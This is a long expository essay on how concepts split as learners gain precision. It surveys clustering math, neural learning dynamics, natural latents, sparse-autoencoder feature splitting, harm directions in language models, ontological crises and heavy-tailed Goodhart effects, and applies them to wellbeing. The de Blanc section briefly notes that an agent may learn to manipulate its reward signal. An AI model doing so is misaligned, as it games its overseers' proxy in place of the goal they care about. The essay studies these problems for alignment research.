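A curve with one peak can still contain more than one kind. In the American survey that Schilling and colleagues used, men averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 2.75, and the combined curve had one peak, even though textbooks often use the heights of men and women as an example of a chart with two. The spread comes from differences between people rather than errors in measuring them, so separating the groups requires measuring something else, not using a better tape measure.

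Two peaks in a distribution can also be misleading. In a 1914 photograph, 175 college students stand in rows by height, and the rows seem to form two peaks, although all the students are men. A superhuman learner would therefore need enough data as well as precise instruments.

### Splitting by cooling

A learner with precise readings will still miss a distinction if it has to describe them with too few groups. Rose (1998), in *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems*, describes a method that starts with one group and adds more as it sorts the data more exactly. Each item $x$ belongs to each group $j$ with probability

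$$p(j \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x - y_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert x - y_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

where $y_j$ is the centre of the group. The number $T$ is called the temperature, by analogy with physics, and $1/T$ measures how precisely the program sorts. At a very high temperature, distance hardly matters. Every item belongs almost equally to every group, so all the centres sit at the average of the data and there is in effect one group. As the temperature falls, distance matters more, and at some point the centres move apart.

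Rose proves that a group splits when the temperature falls to

$$T_c = 2\lambda_{\max}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the group's variance in the direction in which it is most spread out. In other words, a group divides once the precision $1/T$ passes $1/(2\lambda_{\max})$, and it divides along that direction. Widely spread groups split early, while compact ones stay whole until the sorting is very precise. *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization*, a Caltech thesis on the method, points out that a series of such splits produces a hierarchy of groups.

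Measured with the dealer's better balance, the densities in the whole pile have a variance of about 0.0365, so the pile splits when the temperature falls to 0.073. Each new group has a variance of only 0.0004, so neither splits again until the temperature is near 0.0008. The program finds two groups over a ninetyfold range of temperatures, which is a good sign that the division is real.

But the threshold depends only on how spread out a group is, so a group can split even if it contains no separate kinds. The crude balance's errors add to the variance of the readings, so those readings split at a higher temperature, about 0.25. They split into heavy and light readings, which match the two minerals poorly.

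In Rose's own example, the data came from six round clusters of equal spread. As the cooling continued, the program found two groups, then three, and eventually all six. When the precision rose by another three-quarters, it found nineteen. Rose calls this an "explosion", and it happens because a round cluster has no widest direction along which to divide. The Swedish diabetes clusters may also be artificial divisions of this sort. Rose suggests testing each set of groups on data the program has not used. A learner with more capacity can find more real categories, but it needs such tests to avoid inventing others.

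### Animals before birds

Learning networks also tend to acquire broad categories before narrow ones. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains this using a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network receives the name of an item, such as a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose, and learns to predict the item's properties. It has one layer of units between input and output, and each layer only adds up weighted signals from the one before.

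The relations between items and properties can be broken down into separate distinctions, such as animal against plant or bird against fish. Each distinction has a strength $s$, which is larger if it accounts for more of the data. Animal against plant is stronger than bird against fish because it says something about all four items instead of just two. If the network starts with almost no knowledge, represented by a small number $\epsilon$, the time it takes to learn a distinction is approximately

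$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. In words, a distinction twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. For example, if $\epsilon$ is 0.01, a distinction of strength 2 takes about $2.6\tau$ and one of strength 1 takes about $4.6\tau$.

This result depends on the middle layer. Without it, the time is $\tau\ln(s/\epsilon)$, or $5.3\tau$ and $4.6\tau$ for the same two distinctions, so the network learns them at nearly the same time.

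The network makes characteristic mistakes after it learns the broad distinction but before it learns the narrow one. Its prediction that a salmon can fly grows stronger, because a salmon is an animal and some animals fly, then weakens as the network learns to separate fish from birds. Similarly, someone who knew only the category "jade" could find sodium in one piece and wrongly expect it in all the others.

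Saxe and colleagues also work out when a network can learn a category at all. Suppose a category consists of $K_o$ objects that tend to share $K_f$ features, in a world of $N_o$ objects and $N_f$ features. Members have each of the shared features with probability $p$, and features occur elsewhere with a lower probability $q$. The network fails to learn the category unless

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}} > 1$$

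Suppose the first fraction equals 1, and 30 objects share 30 features in a world of 1,000 objects and 1,600 features. The left side is then 0.71, so the network does not learn the category. If all four numbers double, the left side becomes 1.42 and the network learns it, although the category still has the same share of the world's objects and features. A learner that has encountered more objects, and knows more features of each, can therefore find categories that a less experienced learner would miss.

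The theory is exact only for this very simple kind of network, but in earlier simulations a more complicated network learned in the same order. It first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. The order of learning is a poor guide to splits that regroup things, such as the change from "consumption" to "tuberculosis".

### Concepts that two learners can share

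If a superhuman learner divided the world differently from people, it might be unable to say anything in their terms. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one learner can be sure that its concepts can be translated from another's. They treat a concept as a latent, a variable that a learner infers instead of observing directly. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural over two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, if it meets two conditions:

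- **mediation**: once a learner knows $\Lambda$, neither part gives any further information about the other, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$
- **redundancy**: either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a container. Measuring any moderately large portion gives the temperature of the whole, so redundancy holds. Once someone knows the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one portion provide almost no information about those in a distant portion, so mediation holds too.

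The theorem concerns two learners who make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ and whose latents both satisfy mediation. The first learner can guarantee that her latent is a function of the second learner's, whatever latent the second uses, if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy.

The "if" part holds because anything that can be worked out from each part alone is information the parts share, and the second learner's latent has to contain all of that information. For the "only if" part, Wentworth and Lorell note that the second learner might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its latent, since either trivially satisfies mediation. For the first learner's latent to be recoverable from the second's in both cases, it has to be recoverable from each part.

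The conditions can also hold approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then repeats the process with the same coin. The two answers usually agree. Her second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first answer, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer.

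Wentworth and Lorell's conditions apply well to jade, though it is not one of their examples. Suppose someone breaks a stone into two chips. Testing either chip shows whether the stone is jade, so "jade" satisfies redundancy. It fails mediation, because someone who knows only that the stone is jade, and then finds sodium in one chip, can predict that the other contains sodium too. If half of all jade is jadeite, the chips share one more bit of information, namely which mineral they are made of.

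"Jade" can still be translated despite that failure, because a latent that satisfies redundancy alone is a function of any latent that satisfies mediation. If the mineral accounts for everything the chips have in common, a mineralogist who knows the mineral can always work out whether the stone is jade, but a trader who knows only that the stone is jade can't work out which mineral it is.

The guarantee is weaker when one learner is far more capable than people. It requires the two learners to make the same predictions, and a superhuman learner would make better ones about many things, so the theorem would cover only the parts of the world that people already predict equally well. It also shows only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the learners would still have to find it.

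### Features that divide as the dictionary grows

Researchers can look for categories inside existing language models. While a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder approximates this list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary and train the autoencoder to reproduce the model's states accurately with as few entries at a time as possible. They label each entry, or feature, by looking at the text that activates it.

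*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a small dictionary that had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In larger dictionaries used on the same kind of data, this feature split into separate ones for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Making the dictionary larger does not change the language model, although the splitting that results looks like a learner acquiring finer categories. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that some features in larger dictionaries combined several features from smaller ones. This would be unexpected if a larger dictionary only added detail, so it is a problem for researchers' earlier hope that a large enough dictionary would list the model's true features and that splitting was progress towards that list.

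The training method also encourages splitting. Suppose a model represents "red" and "square" separately. A dictionary with just those two entries needs both to describe a red square. With a third entry for "red square", it needs only one, so training favours adding that entry even though the model has no such feature. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) analyses a toy example of this kind and proposes, as a remedy, choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest total description of the data. "Red square" then gets its own entry only if red squares are common enough to justify it.

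*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* argues that this kind of tool cannot avoid splitting hierarchies, so a split is not evidence that the model lacks the broader category. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives a more extreme example. On one simple dataset, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 entries beats the best two-entry dictionary on a score that combines accuracy with the number of entries in use.

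The same review discusses absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over part of a broader one. For instance, an "animal" entry might stay inactive for dogs because the "dog" entry already includes what dogs share with other animals. Someone reading the dictionary might conclude that the model had no general category of animals, although the dictionary described the model's states correctly.

Feature splitting is therefore weak evidence that a model has split a category. Researchers can learn more by changing one aspect of the model's internal state and seeing what else changes, as others did with dopamine in rats.

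### One direction of harm or several

Language models learn about harm from text and from training that teaches them to decline harmful requests. Researchers commonly study how a model represents harmfulness by subtracting its average internal state for harmless requests from its average state for harmful ones. The difference is a direction, and the further along it a request's internal state lies, the more that state resembles the model's state for harmful requests.

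Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, looked for directions for 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They found each direction by training a simple classifier instead of subtracting averages. In the Llama model they studied, the directions were nearly parallel. A single dimension accounted for at least 95 per cent of their combined squared length at every layer but one.

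But when Shah and colleagues removed each classifier's direction from the model's states and trained new classifiers, the new ones were also accurate. Some information about harmfulness therefore lay outside the original directions. Each original classifier also learned from only ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones from a general collection, which weakens the evidence for a single direction. The classifiers may have partly learned what was distinctive about that collection, which would make their directions look alike. Their average accuracy fell from 90 per cent on similar prompts to 65 per cent on prompts from other sources.

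*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) also supports a common direction. It finds one direction at each layer and tracks a prompt's position along it through the model. Harmful prompts start near zero and move steadily in the harmful direction through the middle layers, while harmless ones show no consistent drift. The pattern held across four model families and varied kinds of harm. But a direction chosen to separate all harmful prompts from harmless ones will reflect whatever the harmful prompts share, so finding it does not rule out differences among them.

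Such a direction can differ between layers of a model. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) compared the directions for self-harm at different layers of four models. In neighbouring layers they were similar, with cosines between 0.76 and 0.92, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Between the first and last thirds of a model, the cosines were 0.14 to 0.38. Anyone who claims that harm has one direction therefore has to specify the layer.

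Models also contain information about which kind of harm a request involves. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) read a single refusal score from a model's internal state, and also trained a classifier on that state to tell ten kinds of harm apart. The classifier averaged 0.937, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It already scored 0.903 at the model's first block, before most of the processing, so it could have relied largely on vocabulary. A request about fraud uses different words from one about violence, whether or not the model treats them as different kinds of harm.

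Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, dealt with this problem better by pairing requests that differed in harmfulness but had similar wording. One pair asks for a plan to grow either illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes in a hidden indoor operation. They calculated a general harm direction from all the categories together and a separate direction for each of 11 categories. They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

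$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat v_g)\,\hat v_g$$

Here $v_c$ is the direction for category $c$, and $\hat v_g$ is the general direction, scaled to length 1. The remainder, $\tilde v_c$, is at right angles to the general direction. If harmfulness were entirely general, the remainder would carry information about a request's topic but not about whether it was harmful.

To test this, Park and colleagues added each remainder to a model's internal state while it read harmless requests, and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. The remainder for hate, harassment and violence and the one for adult content both greatly increased the number of "yes" answers in all three models. The remainders for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and those for the other five categories, such as fraud and financial advice, had little effect.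 The order of the categories was very similar across the models, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.97.

Adding a remainder at one layer also usually strengthened the general harm signal at later layers, more than adding a random direction did. So some kinds of harm have their own representation, which contributes to the general one as the model processes the request.

Researchers have also separated harmfulness from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm. Changing a model's state along the harmfulness direction tended to change its answer from no to yes, but changing it along the refusal direction did not. The harmfulness directions also differed more between kinds of harm than the refusal directions did. Park and colleagues found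 a similar contrast in one model, Qwen. The remainder for hate raised the rate of "yes" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1 per cent of harmless requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised the rate of "yes" answers by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1 per cent of those requests.

Other studies have found different divisions. *HarmThoughts* (2026) examined the reasoning that models write out before answering and found distinct directions for different kinds of harmful behaviour in that reasoning. *The Pain Axis* (2026) studied 25 models and found that directions for pain, fear, sadness and general negative emotion behave differently, even though the researchers constructed them the same way. This is evidence about how models represent pain and does not show that they feel any.

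These results suggest that language models have both a shared representation of harm and some more specific ones. They do not show that the models split harm by themselves, because the researchers supplied the categories. Most of those categories are topics of requests, so they have little to do with whether harm means being worse off than before or than one would otherwise have been. The three models that Park and colleagues compared are of similar size, so their study cannot show whether a more capable model would divide harm more finely.

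### Keeping the coarse category

The two mathematical models of learning differ in what happens to a broad category after it splits. In Rose's method, the centre of the old group disappears when the new groups move apart, and only the history of the splits shows that they were once one group. In the network that Saxe and colleagues studied, each distinction has its own coordinate in the internal state. When the network learns to tell birds from fish, it adds a coordinate for that distinction and keeps the one for animals and plants at full strength.

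Park and colleagues' findings look more like the second model, since general harmfulness and some specific kinds of harm are present together. A learner that gains finer categories also has a practical reason to keep the broad one if it still supports useful predictions. For example, someone who can identify every mineral in a carving can still use "jade" to predict that it will be tough.

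## What happens to a goal when its concept splits

A broad category can stay useful for prediction after it splits, but a goal that depends on it may no longer determine what to do. Suppose a medical program's goal is to improve a patient's memory, and a drug would help her acquire skills but make it harder for her to recall events. Knowing more about the brain will not settle whether the program should recommend the drug.

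An agent's ontology, as the term is used here, is the set of things and states in its model of the world. The agent faces an ontological crisis when it improves that model and its goal still refers to things the model no longer contains. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site whose members often write about AI, gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God. She may find that many of her aims no longer make sense, and she has to rebuild them from what she now thinks the world is like.

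### Carrying a goal to a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and the old goal would then give no value to any state of that model.

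Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the programmers care about the world, the signal is only a proxy for it, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

He instead proposes a way to translate the goal between models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation. For each action $x$, a table $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a table $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 marks the new one. The goal is a function $U$ that assigns a number to each state of the old model.

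The translation uses two maps. One, $\phi$, takes each new state to a set of probabilities over old states. The other, $\psi$, goes from old states to new ones. De Blanc wants each model to be able to stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The reverse should also work, and both models should predict similar observations. The agent therefore looks for the pair of maps that makes this total as small as possible:

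$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. Once the agent has $\phi$, the value of a new state is the average value of the old states it corresponds to.

De Blanc's example is an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor is four squares long. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program searched for the best maps between the old squares and the new ones, starting from ten random points. The best result matched each end with the same end, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old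 third. It divided the new middle square almost equally between the old second and third. The right end therefore keeps a value of 1 and the other squares keep 0, as most people would expect.

The result is less obvious if the goal was to stand on the second square. The new second square would then have a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The 0.5 comes from the shape of the corridor, not from the reason anyone wanted the agent on the second square. If the programmers put the agent there to guard a door, the middle square might be worthless to them. The method preserves predictions, but what people care about may depend on a difference that hardly affects those predictions.

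De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It doesn't cover continuous models, new sensors or time steps of different lengths. He also leaves open how an agent should extend a goal that assigns values to only some states. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* thought any specific algorithm was premature while so many philosophical questions remained open. Another asked why he chose the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different answers depending on which distribution comes first. De Blanc meant the paper to start work on the problem, and it makes the problem precise enough to see what a solution would have to do.

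### Several translations that fit

De Blanc looks for the best single translation, while the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asks what happens if there are several good ones. Armstrong calls it "model splintering" when the concepts of one model break down in the next.

In a simplified version of his example, a robot has to collect red objects. Every red object it has seen is a smooth cube, and every blue one is a furry egg. Its improved model records texture and shape as well as colour, so "collect red things", "collect smooth things" and "collect cubes" all fit its past successes. The goal splinters when the robot finds a furry red cube, which it should collect under the first and third goals but not the second.

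Finer concepts don't always have this effect. If the robot learns to tell red from reddish purple, but every reasonable restatement of its goal still picks out the same objects, the goal survives. Armstrong has to limit the comparison to "natural" restatements, because someone can always invent a contrived one, such as "collect red things except this one". He relies on simplicity to exclude these but has no exact measure of it.

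Armstrong also imagines an ancient Greek machine that Homer has programmed to increase people's honour. Honour has since split into reputation, personal integrity, chastity, vengeance and a right to precedence, among other things, and a modern reader would not want the machine to increase all of them. Armstrong expects happiness to split too. In later work with Rebecca Gorman, he calls the task of extending a goal to a new model value extrapolation.

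### Two and six standard deviations

A program could treat a split as harmless if the successors nearly always rise and fall together. Suppose "wellbeing" splits into pleasure and the satisfaction of considered desires, and that across ordinary lives the two have a correlation of 0.9. If both follow bell curves, and one measures each in standard deviations from its average, then

$$E[Y \mid X = x] = 0.9x$$

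where $X$ is the successor that the program selects for and $Y$ is the other. Outcomes 2 standard deviations above average on pleasure will average 1.8 on desires. At 6 on pleasure, the average is 5.4. The gap has grown from 0.2 to 0.6.

Lewis (2014) explained such gaps in the forum essay *Why the tails come apart*. He noticed that the best basketball players are very tall but are not the tallest men. In his toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other. Suppose ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence. Probably none of them is also 2 above average in conscientiousness. About forty times as many people are 3 above average in intelligence, and around ten of those will be at least 2 above in conscientiousness. Their totals of 5 or more beat the 4 that a typical member of the cleverest group has. So the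 richest people are clever but are usually not the cleverest. (Lewis calls the multiplier in the formula R-squared, but it is the correlation itself.)

This alone hardly threatens a goal. An outcome at 5.4 is still extraordinarily good, and a person who had asked for satisfied desires and received pleasure would have little to complain about. The threat is more serious if the difference between the successors has heavy tails, meaning that very large differences are rare but far more common than on a bell curve.

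To compare the two cases, suppose the program selects for $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the successor people turn out to care about and $X$ is an independent discrepancy. In the table below, $V$ has a normal distribution and its correlation with $U$ is always 0.9. $X$ has a normal distribution in one column and a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, in the other. Its standard deviation is the same in both.

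| $U$, in standard deviations above average | Average $V$, bell-curve discrepancy | Average $V$, heavy-tailed discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 0.7 |

The columns agree at 2 standard deviations, so someone who tested the program on moderately good outcomes would not notice a problem. At 6 standard deviations, most of the gain is gone. An outcome can score that high because $V$ is extremely high or because the discrepancy is huge, and with heavy tails the latter is much more likely.

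Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the discrepancy has a sufficiently heavier tail than $V$, selecting for ever higher $U$ brings the average of $V$ back to its value without selection. If the discrepancy has light enough tails and $V$ is unbounded, the average of $V$ grows without limit. Both theorems assume that $V$ and the discrepancy are independent, which the researchers think is probably false in practice. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) describes a matching result in statistics. When measurement errors have fatter tails than the quantity of interest, a good estimate mostly ignores extreme readings.

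Other work shows that selecting on a measure can harm the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the discrepancy between the measure and the goal follows a power law, the two can become negatively correlated at the extremes. It also constructs a case in which pushing the measure further harms the goal without limit, even though the discrepancy averages zero. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. In one of its examples, large discrepancies occur mostly where the goal is low, so maximising the measure tends to select outcomes that are bad by the goal.

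We do not know whether the successors of wellbeing differ in this heavy-tailed way. An addict can crave cocaine intensely without enjoying it, which is one reason to suspect that the successors might, but one drug cannot establish the shape of a distribution. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers roughly as people would, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. This result is mildly reassuring about those models, but it concerns errors in copying people's ratings, not gaps between pleasure and desire.

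### Outcomes nobody has judged

The correlation of 0.9 also describes a particular population of lives. A system that can create situations unlike any in that population has no reason to expect the same correlation in them. The blogger Scott Alexander discussed this problem in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), which credits Lewis's essay.

Alexander begins with surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries come out on top when people rate their lives on a ladder, Latin American countries when the measure is positive emotion, and African countries when it is how meaningful people find their lives. He thinks "happiness" is still a real concept, since everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain. A child learns the word from clear cases like these, which don't determine whether "happiness" means positive emotion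 or a good rating on the ladder. Two people can therefore learn slightly different concepts and agree for years without noticing the difference.

Alexander thinks moral theories work in the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict rules all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. He compares their theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track as far as West Oakland and then run to opposite ends of the map. Someone who tries to follow every theory at once has no difficulty until the theories diverge, when it becomes impossible.

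Alexander doubts that correlated bell curves are the right picture for morality. Men with the strongest arms still have fairly strong grips, but a universe full of euphoric nervous tissue, which some utilitarians might have to call ideal, is an abomination by religious standards. His doubt seems justified, and it makes the formula above too optimistic for such cases, because the formula assumes that more of one successor always brings more of the other on average.

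### Why value concepts might split further

In *Conceptual Fragmentation and the Rise of Eliminativism*, Taylor and Vickers forecast that most scientific concepts will fragment. They list twenty concepts, including species, memory, health and life, that philosophers and scientists accept, or take seriously, as having several meanings. Taylor and Vickers call it crude to infer from this list that other concepts will fragment, and they add a three-step account of how fragmentation happens.

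The process starts when people try to define a word and every definition meets a counterexample. Defining "bachelor" as "unmarried man", for example, wrongly includes the Pope. After enough failures, researchers stop asking which definition is correct and ask which are useful, and they find several, each for a different purpose. Taylor and Vickers say that anyone who thinks a concept has one meaning needs to explain where this process fails.

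Taylor and Vickers's list of fragmented concepts is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose concepts that philosophers already argue about. A fair test would also count concepts that have stayed whole. They do give an example of one, "boiled egg". Nobody has needed that concept to explain many different things, and they expect that it would fragment if somebody did.

Harm and wellbeing are not on the list, but they are less like "boiled egg" than they used to be, because economists now put wellbeing into equations and computer scientists have written formulas for harm that give different results for the same patients. On Taylor and Vickers's account, a word acquires several useful definitions in this way. Fletcher could reply that the process fails at the last step for wellbeing, because its useful definitions all describe aspects of one thing.

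People can use "wellbeing" for both pleasure and satisfied desires because the two usually occur together, much as the two kinds of mass are nearly equal at low speeds. A superhuman learner that could change what people enjoy without changing what they want, or create new people as easily as it helped existing ones, would produce many cases in which the things we call wellbeing separate. People would then have to make judgements that their past use of the word had not prepared them for.

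### Why they might hold together

Botanists know that weeds are not a natural group, but gardeners have no reason to give up the word, because it means plants that people do not want where they are. "Harm" and "wellbeing" may also group things by human concerns rather than by any hidden structure. If so, a learner could discover any number of differences between painful states without showing that "harm" was several things.

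The example of weeds shows that a hidden difference is not enough to split a value concept. But people's concerns can also diverge, as engineers' concerns did with "hard". Paul craves cocaine even though he no longer enjoys it and has decided to give it up, so his own concerns conflict.

Another argument is that to predict how a jury will decide, or what a patient will complain about, a learner has to represent what people mean by "harm", however finely it divides the world for other purposes. If the everyday concept is also a natural latent, there may even be a guarantee that the learner can translate it. This is a strong reason to think that a superhuman learner would have the human concept, but not that it would act on it. A good forecaster of elections need not share the voters' aims. Knowing a vague concept perfectly also doesn't make it precise. The learner might correctly predict that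 six people in ten will call an act harmful and four will not, or that their answers will depend on how someone phrases the question.

Some moral realists expect value concepts to improve while still referring to the same things, as the concept of temperature did when physicists revised their theories of it. Richard Boyd applies his view of natural kinds to goodness. Friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life and other things that meet important human needs tend to support one another. On his view, "good" refers to this cluster and the mechanisms that hold it together, because the cluster has guided people's use of the word over time. People can therefore discover that they were wrong about what is good.

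Peter Railton gives a similar account of what is good for a person. He imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, so milk would make him worse and clear liquids would help. On Railton's view, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because, if he knew this, he would want himself to want them. Railton accepts that a theory may revise what people believed about their good, provided it keeps enough of what they used the concept for.

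Boyd and Railton give good reasons not to treat every correction as a split, but their accounts are less reassuring about extreme cases. The members of Boyd's cluster hold together because they support one another in human life, and a system that could supply pleasure without friendship might break that link. Boyd expects clusters to leave some cases undecided. Lonnie's case is easy because one fact settles it, but two fully informed versions of Paul might give him different advice if they had learned the same facts in a different order.

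Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons object to Boyd's view with a variation on Putnam's story. On their Moral Twin Earth, people's use of "good" has been guided by a different property from the one that guides ours. If the word worked as "water" does, visitors from Earth who argued with the inhabitants about what is good would be talking about a different thing from them. Horgan and Timmons think the two sides would really disagree. If they are right, the word's role in deciding what to do gives it a single meaning, and that role could survive the discovery that the word describes several things.

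### Finer concepts, vague words and changed goals

An AI that understood wellbeing better than we do would not necessarily stop promoting it. Three claims are easy to confuse here, though none implies the others: that the AI has finer concepts than people, that the human concept has no single referent, and that the AI's goal changes.

The mathematics of learning and the experiments on language models mainly concern whether a learner has finer concepts, which a learner can have without the original category splitting. For example, a chemist who can weigh atoms can tell chlorine's isotopes apart, but "chlorine" still refers to one element.

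Taylor and Vickers's forecast and the disputes about Paul and about Batman's golf clubs bear on whether the human concept has a single referent. If they show that it lacks one, that result doesn't depend on anybody building a superhuman learner. "Mass" referred partially to two quantities in Newton's day, long before anyone had the finer concepts. Boyd and Railton, and the comparison with weeds, give reasons against the claim that value words lack a single referent. The argument from prediction gives no reason against it, because a learner can represent a concept that has no single referent.

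Whether the learner's goal changes depends on how the goal is built into it. De Blanc's agent has a crisis because its goal is defined over the states of one model and the agent replaces that model. An agent may avoid the crisis if it keeps its old categories and adds finer ones, or if its goal refers only to a sensor reading, though a sensor-based goal has the fault that de Blanc points out. Divergence at the extremes shows how much people could lose if the learner settles on the wrong successor, but it doesn't show that the goal will change.

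The blog post *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* makes the much stronger claim that a mind capable of pioneering science would have to let its values drift. It argues that people survive large changes in their view of the world because they have no single fixed goal, and different parts of a mind react to the change in different ways and then merge. On this view, a machine rigidly devoted to making paperclips would never understand the world well enough to be dangerous. The description of people is plausible, but there may be other ways to survive such a change. De Blanc's agent in the corridor replaces its model and still heads for the right end. A corridor is far simpler than a scientific revolution, but the example shows that a new model does not by itself require a new goal.

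### What the goal could become

Suppose a system has to promote a patient's wellbeing, and her life now scores 4 for pleasure and 4 for satisfying her considered desires. It can offer her three treatments.

| Treatment | Pleasure | Considered desires |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 10 |

The goal could pass to one successor concept, as the word "fish" passed to cod and herring. The system would then choose A if that successor was pleasure and C if it was considered desires. It would have a definite goal, and the other successor would matter only when it helped achieve that goal.

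The goal could also become a weighting, as it did for the middle square of the corridor. With equal weights, B wins with 6, against 5.5 for C and 5 for A. If pleasure has two-thirds of the weight, A wins with about 6.3. Somebody or something has to set the weights and decide how a point of pleasure compares with a point of desire. A commenter on Alexander's essay suggested a more cautious rule for combining moral theories, which is to scale them so that they roughly agree about familiar cases and then pick the option whose lowest score is highest, in this case B.

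Alternatively, the system could keep the umbrella concept and aim at whatever people would call better for the patient. It would have to learn how they use "wellbeing", including how the use varies between a clinic and a dinner with friends. It would also need a way to choose whose judgement counts and to handle treatments so strange that people's answers depend on how the system describes them.

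The goal might also leave cases undecided where the successor concepts disagree. B improves on the patient's present life in both respects, so the system could recommend B over leaving her as she is, but it would have no basis for choosing between A and B. Armstrong suggests that a system should become more cautious at such points, or ask people what they want. He adds that asking works when people have a preference they have not spelled out. The patient may know at once that she would rather have B. But if she has never had a preference between A and B, her answer will be a new decision, and the system cannot treat it as a report of what her wellbeing was all along.
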